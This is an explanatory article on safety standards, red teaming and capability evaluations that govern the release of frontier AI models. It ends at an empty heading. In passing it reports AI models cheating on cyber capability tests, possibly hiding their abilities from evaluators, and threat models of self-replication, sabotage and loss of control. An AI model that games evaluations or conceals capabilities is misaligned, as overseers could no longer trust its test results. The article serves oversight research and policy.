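# Safety standards and red teaming as conditions for releasing large AI models

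## What are release requirements for AI models, and where did they come from?

A release requirement is a condition that an AI developer must meet before anyone outside the company can use a new model. It can come from a law, an agreement with a government, or the company's own policy. Most of these conditions concern testing. Some people check whether the model can do dangerous things, others try to defeat its safeguards, and someone with the authority to block the release decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The requirements discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

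OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Before the release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, abilities and safeguards), more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous uses, engineers trained it to refuse many harmful requests, and staff attacked the launch version once more on 10 March 2023. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the model was out by 15 March. No law required any of this. OpenAI set the condition for release, picked the testers and judged the result, and much of what governments have tried since would give one of those jobs to someone else.

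### The life of a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with further examples and human ratings until it follows instructions and declines certain requests. The model is usable well before this training ends, and employees often use it to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment.

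Testing a model overlaps with building its safeguards. OpenAI examined several versions of GPT-4 before release and repeated the adversarial tests as it added new layers of protection.

The developer then releases the model, in one step or several. In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first, watches what happens, and then widens access. General release opens the model to everyone, either as a service or as an open-weight model, a file of parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Developers keep changing the model after release by updating it, attaching new tools, and loosening or tightening its filters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did not cover custom fine-tuning or image abilities, so enabling either one later would have given users a capability outside the card's scope.

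A release check takes place after testing and before anyone outside the developer gets access, and a careful scheme repeats it each time access widens. This timing is convenient for a regulator because the developer wants to sell the model and so has a reason to cooperate. But it is also rather late, because staff may have already used the model for months, and its weights (the numbers that training produced) are on servers that a thief might reach. For an open-weight model, the release check is also the last effective one, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

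### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Safeguards are measures that keep such an ability from causing harm: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

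In its reporting on GPT-4, OpenAI described two versions of the model, an early one with minimal protections and the one it launched. The early version shows what the model can do, the launch version shows what users can get it to do, and the difference shows what the safeguards achieved. OpenAI judged the launch version significantly safer but conceded that its protections "remain brittle in some cases". A release decision based on residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, therefore depends on those safeguards continuing to work.

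In red teaming, people or machines act as adversaries to search for a system's failures. US Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

In ordinary testing, by contrast, the tester runs a fixed set of inputs and counts how often the output is bad. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 as well. It wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, labeled the answers using classifiers and human analysis, and compared versions of the model on the results. A red teamer chooses each attempt based on the response to the last one, and so collects failures without measuring a failure rate. In practice, the distinction isn't always clear. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it used "red team" loosely, to cover stress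 tests and boundary tests that look for edge cases, and that it wanted clearer terms partly to avoid false assurances.

Penetration testing is older and narrower than AI red teaming. An authorised attacker tries to break into a computer system, and it is usually clear whether the attempt succeeded. Someone red teaming an AI model is testing its behaviour, and may work entirely from an ordinary user's account. The executive order's definition therefore covers harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. Penetration testers check whether a thief could steal the model's weights, and a company could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

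An independent evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer, with no financial stake in it, that tests the model or reviews the evidence. Outsiders who are paid to red team a model are not necessarily independent evaluators.

### Two precedents from OpenAI

The best-known early case of holding a language model back is GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. In February 2019 OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), announced the model and declined to publish it, out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The public got a version about 8% of the size. As MIT Technology Review recounted, the company recast this as a "staged release" only in May, when it published a second version roughly a quarter of the full size. Partners in AI and security research received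 the larger ones. (The stages here were bigger and bigger models. Today the phrase usually means one model and a growing circle of users.)

OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed in May: how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might build the same thing, signs of real-world misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. In August it released a version with 774 million parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* named four research organisations studying the models, and said that a partner's findings or malicious use could still change the plan to publish the full version.

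OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after first announcing it, and reported its findings in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, and the small gap made OpenAI more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too low for a detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time of the release.

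These results were mixed, and it is hard to say what results would have stopped the release, because OpenAI's announcements list factors to weigh but no pass mark. Withholding the model also only delayed others from having one like it. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two Brown University graduate students without a background in language modelling also replicated it. The same article reports that many researchers were annoyed that they could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. Still, the GPT-2 release produced a workable procedure, which was to release a model in steps, let outsiders study the next version before the public gets it, and publish what they find.

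With GPT-4, the emphasis moved to expert red teaming. OpenAI recruited people from chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, healthcare and other fields, and gave them early versions of the model as well as versions with protections still in development. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers came mostly from English-speaking, Western countries and from academic or industry backgrounds, which probably shaped what they looked for. It did not regard the exercise as a comprehensive evaluation.

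The ARC test shows the limits most clearly. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But OpenAI added that a reliable judgement about the launch model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning for the task. OpenAI released GPT-4 before that work was done. The most novel danger on the list had therefore received only a preliminary check, on a model other than the one released, and no outside tester could insist on more.

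### Promises, and a duty to report

In the same month, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. The US government pursued testing instead. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, partly through independent experts, according to the White House fact sheet archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most of these companies already ran their own red teams. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the agreement by all seven to allow outside testing before public release was new. Eight more companies signed in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*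 (2023) records.

The commitments had two weaknesses. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The fuller text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* also limits the commitments about particular models to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which it illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The red teaming commitment therefore did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. Both sides treated the arrangement as provisional, and the companies intended it to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

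On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Its legal basis for this was the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if it came with safeguards, so the definition depended on the model's capabilities rather than the risk that remained after safeguards. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological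 sequences.

Companies had to report, among other things, the results of their red-team tests and what they had done to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until then, companies were to report any red teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that ran no such tests in that period had no results to report, and the reporting section gave no official the power to hold up a release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

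In November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public body that could test AI models itself. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework" and launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States set up an institute of the same name within NIST. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration renamed CAISI again in October 2026, adding "Super Intelligence" to the title.

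Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had no legal power to demand access.

### The Seoul commitments

A month later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes most of what the earlier government documents lacked. Each company undertakes to assess its models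 before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it will keep the risk below them, and proceeds only if it judges that the residual risk is below those thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agrees to publish all this as a safety framework.

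On paper, this requirement can bar a company from releasing a model, and because it also covers development, it comes close to a conditional pause. The trouble is that the company applies it to itself. It sets the threshold, with advice from its home government as appropriate, considers the findings of independent evaluators, again as appropriate, and then decides whether it has passed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's announcement and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. At the summit, 27 nations also agreed to work on common thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

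### Why the question returned in 2026

The idea then fell out of favour in Washington. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes how the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the Biden-era safety frameworks. In December 2025 the administration also issued an order against state-level AI regulation. The question returned because models were getting better at finding ways into computers. Westword reported that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. The decision was voluntary, and Hatheway objected that the public had come to depend on the judgement of a few executives, and that the next one might choose differently.

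By early May the administration was considering a federal review of new models before release. That same week, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily. The concern had narrowed since 2023. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from broad AI safety towards security, with cyberattacks as the main concern. The order leaves open whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to legally require testing before release, and the Service has put that choice to Congress.

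## What does a safety standard for release have to specify?

Requiring developers to test their models before release leaves open the harder question of which results permit release. OpenAI published no pass mark for GPT-2, and the Seoul commitments left each company to set its own. A safety standard has to specify which models it covers and which risks developers must assess. It also needs capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which developers must add stronger safeguards, and a description of those safeguards. It has to set a risk tolerance, the highest residual risk allowed, and rules for what evidence can show that a model stays within it. Finally, it has to specify who signs the release decision, what the developer publishes, and which later changes to the model require a new assessment.

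The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is probably the most detailed official text of this kind. It is one of three chapters in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts led the drafting for nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as one way to comply with the AI Act.

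### Which models, and which risks

The Code applies to models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. (President Biden's order used a figure ten times higher.) Training compute is easy to count, and developers can calculate it before training starts, but any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. When the Code came out, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it, let developers contest the presumption quickly, or consider capabilities as well as compute.

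The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which contributors from Chinese companies and universities wrote with foreign experts, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. This definition won't go out of date, but a company can't use it to tell whether the rules will apply to a model before building it.

A standard must also specify which versions of a model it covers. In the Code, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards, so a company can't pass by testing only the version it plans to sell. The requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks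 (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The earlier model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second option is generous because the older model need not have gone through the Code's own process, though the company must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

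Every company that signs must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company must also look for risks that the standard doesn't list. The European Commission's text gives five broad headings, from public health to "society as a whole", and the company uses them to identify risks its model could pose at a large scale. This duty matters because a fixed list can include only the dangers its writers had thought of.

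Not every harm belongs in a release standard. The World Internet Conference sorts harms by how fast they spread and how easily people can undo them. For frequent, fast harms, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous capabilities, red teaming and preset thresholds before deployment. This division seems sensible, because a check at release is most valuable when the harm can't be undone later.

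### From a list of risks to a decision

Under the Code, a company starts with a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce risk. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

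Most of the work is analyzing each risk. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, gathers outside information such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a single word such as "moderate", or a percentage range for likelihood with a range of damages in euros.

The Code is stricter about the tests. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation) as the attackers in the scenario could be, and they must try to minimise the chance that the model hides what it can do. They get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the company searched early and found nobody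 qualified. If it found nobody, the company may still go ahead, but it must treat the lack of outside evaluation as extra uncertainty.

The company then judges the model against tiers, which it must already have defined for each of the four listed risks in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model hasn't reached, so that the company has described the next danger level in advance. It must also estimate when one of its models will reach that level. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the benefit is that companies have to decide ahead of time which capabilities would be unacceptable, when they might otherwise use their discretion around the time of launch.

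The company then compares the model with its tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed something, and safeguards that people get around. If the risks are acceptable, both individually and together, the company may proceed. If not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again. The same rule covers development and the company's own use of the model, so a bad result could in principle stop work well before anyone outside the company has access.

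The Code does not specify what probability of a mass-casualty attack would be too high. The European Commission leaves it to each company to choose the tiers, justify them, and judge whether its model passes. Two companies could therefore both follow the procedure, look at the same evidence, and reach opposite decisions.

### Safeguards, signatures and the report

The framework must outline the safeguards the company will need at each tier. The Code doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, but its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and widening access in stages. The safeguards the company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

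The company must name the attackers it is protecting the model's weights against. These must include outside groups about as strong as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The duty does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little.

The Code divides responsibility for risk among people with different interests. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not be in charge of research or products, monitors how they handle those risks. An auditor or someone in a similar role reports to the board on whether the company's risk management is adequate. A company with this arrangement counts as meeting the requirement,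 although other arrangements are possible. The Code does not explicitly give any of these people a veto over a release.

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full capability. It submits all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can judge the model's behavior themselves.

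The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. The Office could therefore receive the complete evidence three weeks after customers get the model. Either way, the company doesn't wait for the Office's approval. The public gets at most a summary, which companies publish only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and which may leave out commercially sensitive details.

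A new assessment is due whenever something materially undermines the original justification. Further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident or a better test could all do this. If the company deliberately changes the model and plans to release the change, it must finish the new assessment first. This kind of rule is meant to catch later additions like those that OpenAI's GPT-4 system card did not cover. For its most capable models, the company also updates the report every six months unless, for example, nothing has changed or a stronger model is less than a month away.

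METR (2025), the successor to the ARC team that tested GPT-4, has turned most of this into a template for a company framework, with sample wording and placeholder sections. METR warns that the template may not fully satisfy the Code and doesn't necessarily reflect METR's view of a good framework.

### The thresholds in company policies

The Code lets companies define the tiers in their own policies. Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, paired each capability level with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and included a promise to pause if the company couldn't provide them in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained a rule that an outsider could apply. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed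 a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that nothing stronger was necessary.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has capability thresholds of a different kind. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards refer to them as CB-1 and CB-2:

- **Non-novel weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
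- **Novel weapons (CB-2).** The model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. The weapons in question could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

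In the definition of CB-2, "otherwise" means roughly a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline prevents each new model from looking harmless just because it adds little to the one before.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-1, it promises filters on inputs and outputs, controls on who gets exemptions from them, continual red teaming, and security measures, and it expects to meet its own recommendation. At CB-2, the more dangerous level, it doesn't commit to the standard it thinks everyone should meet. It recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably, and that security could probably withstand much more capable thieves. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to share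 what it learns about the threats with policymakers. Anthropic explains this difference by saying that a developer that holds back alone may let less careful rivals take the lead.

A third threshold covers AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, most likely inside AI companies at first. A fourth covers automated research, and it shows how hard these definitions are to write. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, the faster year would bring an 81-fold one. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company clarified the threshold in April because readers were unsure whether the February wording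 meant faster progress or more productive researchers. It revised the threshold again in July to specify that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, High means meaningful help to novices with known threats, which is close to Anthropic's CB-1, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

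Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defined the misuse levels largely by whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is already based on risk, although it gives no figure.

The companies agree fairly well on what to worry about but differ in how much of the release decision they settle beforehand. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that don't exist yet, so it now asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that, without such lists, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

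Anthropic has also loosened the link between assessment and release. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not a model is being released, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members, only when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. The reports must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, a comparison that is not part of the EU Code's test of what is acceptable.

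### How the company frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement for each score.

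Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

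The most important result for a release standard is that no company scored even 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Company thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition, in numbers or in words, to show when a model has crossed them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, which is the open-ended duty in the EU Code. Many frameworks also leave companies free to choose how to act at the most critical moments. A company "may consider" pausing development, for example, and it often isn't clear who would decide. Several companies measure their risk against what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this could lower standards across the industry.

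The exact percentages deserve some caution. The study graded documents, so a careless company with a good policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. One author also led the work on the benchmark, so the companies were graded against the group's own idea of good practice. Anthropic's 34% predates the rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Still, the finding on risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the weights, since anyone can check it by looking for a number in the policies.

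### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

A safety standard can set its limit as a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without stronger safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold directly sets how much harm is too much, for instance as a maximum increase in the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. According to AI Frontiers, the standard practice among companies is to compare test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk.

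*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on risk with thresholds based on capabilities. Risk thresholds are better founded because harm is what people ultimately care about, and how much a capability matters depends on who has access to it, how many of them want to do damage, and what stands in their way. But capabilities are much easier to test than risks are to estimate. The paper therefore recommends that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mostly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a particular model.

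An invented example shows how a risk threshold would work. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. With the model and no safeguards, the chance rises to 0.5%, which gives 0.25 successful attacks a year, or one every four years. The model therefore adds an expected 0.2 successful attacks a year.

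Safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk would leave 0.02 attacks a year. If the standard tolerates 0.01, or one extra attack a century, the model fails, and the safeguards would have to stop 95% for it to pass. In general, safeguards must stop at least a fraction 1 − *T*/*R* of the added risk *R*, where *T* is the tolerance.

A safeguard that stops 90% of the risk leaves twice as much residual risk as one that stops 95%, because 10% gets through instead of 5%. A standard therefore needs good evidence about how well safeguards work at high levels of effectiveness, where that evidence is hardest to get.

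The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. The table below varies them one at a time and keeps the tolerance at 0.01.

| Change to the example | Added attacks a year | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 95% |
| 20 attempts a year | 0.08 | 87.5% |
| 200 attempts a year | 0.80 | 98.75% |
| Success rate with the model 0.2% | 0.05 | 80% |
| Success rate with the model 2% | 0.95 | about 98.9% |

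Nobody can currently measure any of these inputs well. People who plan such attacks hide their plans, and so few have succeeded that the base rate is hard to estimate from past attacks. Researchers can test whether a model helps volunteers with laboratory tasks, but they can't run the attack itself, so they have to guess how the results would carry over to a real one. The share of the risk that the safeguards stop depends on attackers who haven't tried yet. The example also assumes that the model doesn't encourage more people to try. If the number rose from 50 to 100, the added risk would be 0.45 attacks a year, and the safeguards would have to stop about 98% of it.

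Even a precise tolerance would cover only one model. If ten developers each used their full tolerance of 0.01 extra attacks a year, together they could add 0.1, twice the rate in the example without AI. A tolerance for society as a whole would have to be divided among developers, which a company can't do alone.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In the invented example, the main claim would be that the model adds no more than 0.01 attacks a year. The smaller claims would cover who might attempt an attack, how much the model helps them, and what share of that help the safeguards block. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step in the argument, which is much harder when a company submits only test results and a conclusion.

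Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that a safety case for frontier AI can use. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, the developer shows that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has the capability. In an alignment argument, the developer shows that the model is unlikely to try to do harm. This is relevant to concerns about the model's own behaviour but does little against human misuse.

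Inability arguments are the simplest, but they get weaker as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It responded by publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model. Other developers will probably also have to move from arguing that a model can't cause harm to arguing that they would stop it from doing so, which takes far more evidence.

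The EU's Model Report is close to a safety case, although the Code doesn't use the term. The company has to justify its conclusion and say what would overturn it. Anthropic's "strong argument" is a looser version. Both depend heavily on who reviews the argument, because a safety case checked only by its author does little more than argue for release.

### Is a numerical tolerance false precision?

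The obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. A tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year looks like an engineering figure, but nuclear power and aviation base such figures on decades of accidents and component failures, and AI has no comparable record. Someone who wants a model to pass can choose 20 attempts instead of 200, and a reader who sees only the final figure may trust it more than an admission that the risk is unknown.

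Anthropic's experience partly supports this objection. The first version of its policy required tests to leave a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't produce such predictions confidently. It had used rough estimates instead. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement for informal estimates.

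But a tolerance is separate from an estimate. It is a decision about how much risk people should have to bear, and it can be made without laboratory results. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that releases a model without an explicit tolerance still makes this decision implicitly, through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. In the example, a company that calls safeguards of 90% "appropriate" has accepted 0.02 attacks a year, even if nobody there calculated that figure. With a written figure, people can also see when someone later relaxes the tolerance.

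This reply seems right about the tolerance, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. It helps to require ranges and make the developer plan for the worst value in each range. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 20 to 200, the safeguards have to stop 98.75% of the added risk, and a developer who thinks that is excessive has a reason to find better evidence. The approach of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also makes errors in the estimates matter less, because the estimates help set capability thresholds in advance and don't decide any single release. They would have companies set the tolerance for now, but they think regulators should eventually do it.

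## How are dangerous abilities measured before release, and how far can the results be trusted?

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Evaluators test for this by giving the model a task, such as taking over a copy of a company network. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. Most decisions to release a model depend on failures, however, and these are harder to interpret because a model may fail for lack of time, tools or clear instructions rather than lack of ability.

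### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what help from AI. A novice trying to make a virus and a criminal already inside a company's network need different kinds of help, so they call for different tests. Evaluators then choose a task that stands in for the harm. In biology, volunteers might try to produce a harmless virus.

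The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. Evaluators write careful instructions, give the model software tools, and connect it to a scaffold, a program that lets it work through many steps without human help. They also set a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They often switch off the filters that would block dangerous requests.

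A model can fail a task once and succeed on the next try, so evaluators repeat each task and score how often the model succeeds or how far it gets. They also need a baseline, because a score on its own doesn't show what the model adds. When they test how much a model helps novices, the natural baseline is a group of novices with internet access but no AI. For hacking tasks, evaluators often use the time a human expert would need.

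The last step is to compare the results with the threshold. A company needs much less evidence to conclude that it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold than to conclude that the model has reached it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI later found that Astra could break out of a web browser's protections and, in a separate test, take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. It then concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If companies had to add safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, those with the weakest tests would be the last to add them.

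### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer

Evaluators can measure only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model. Attackers may have months to work with a released model and will probably find some abilities the evaluators missed.

The token limit alone can change a test result. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short hacking tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. In a later post on computing budgets, AISI reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

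The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Evaluators would need 299 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence. An attacker can also keep trying, and a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, provided that the attempts are independent and that a failed one doesn't alert the victim.

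Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score higher than its skill warrants. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can catch some cheating by reading the records of each run, but they can't find an ability that never appeared in any run.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

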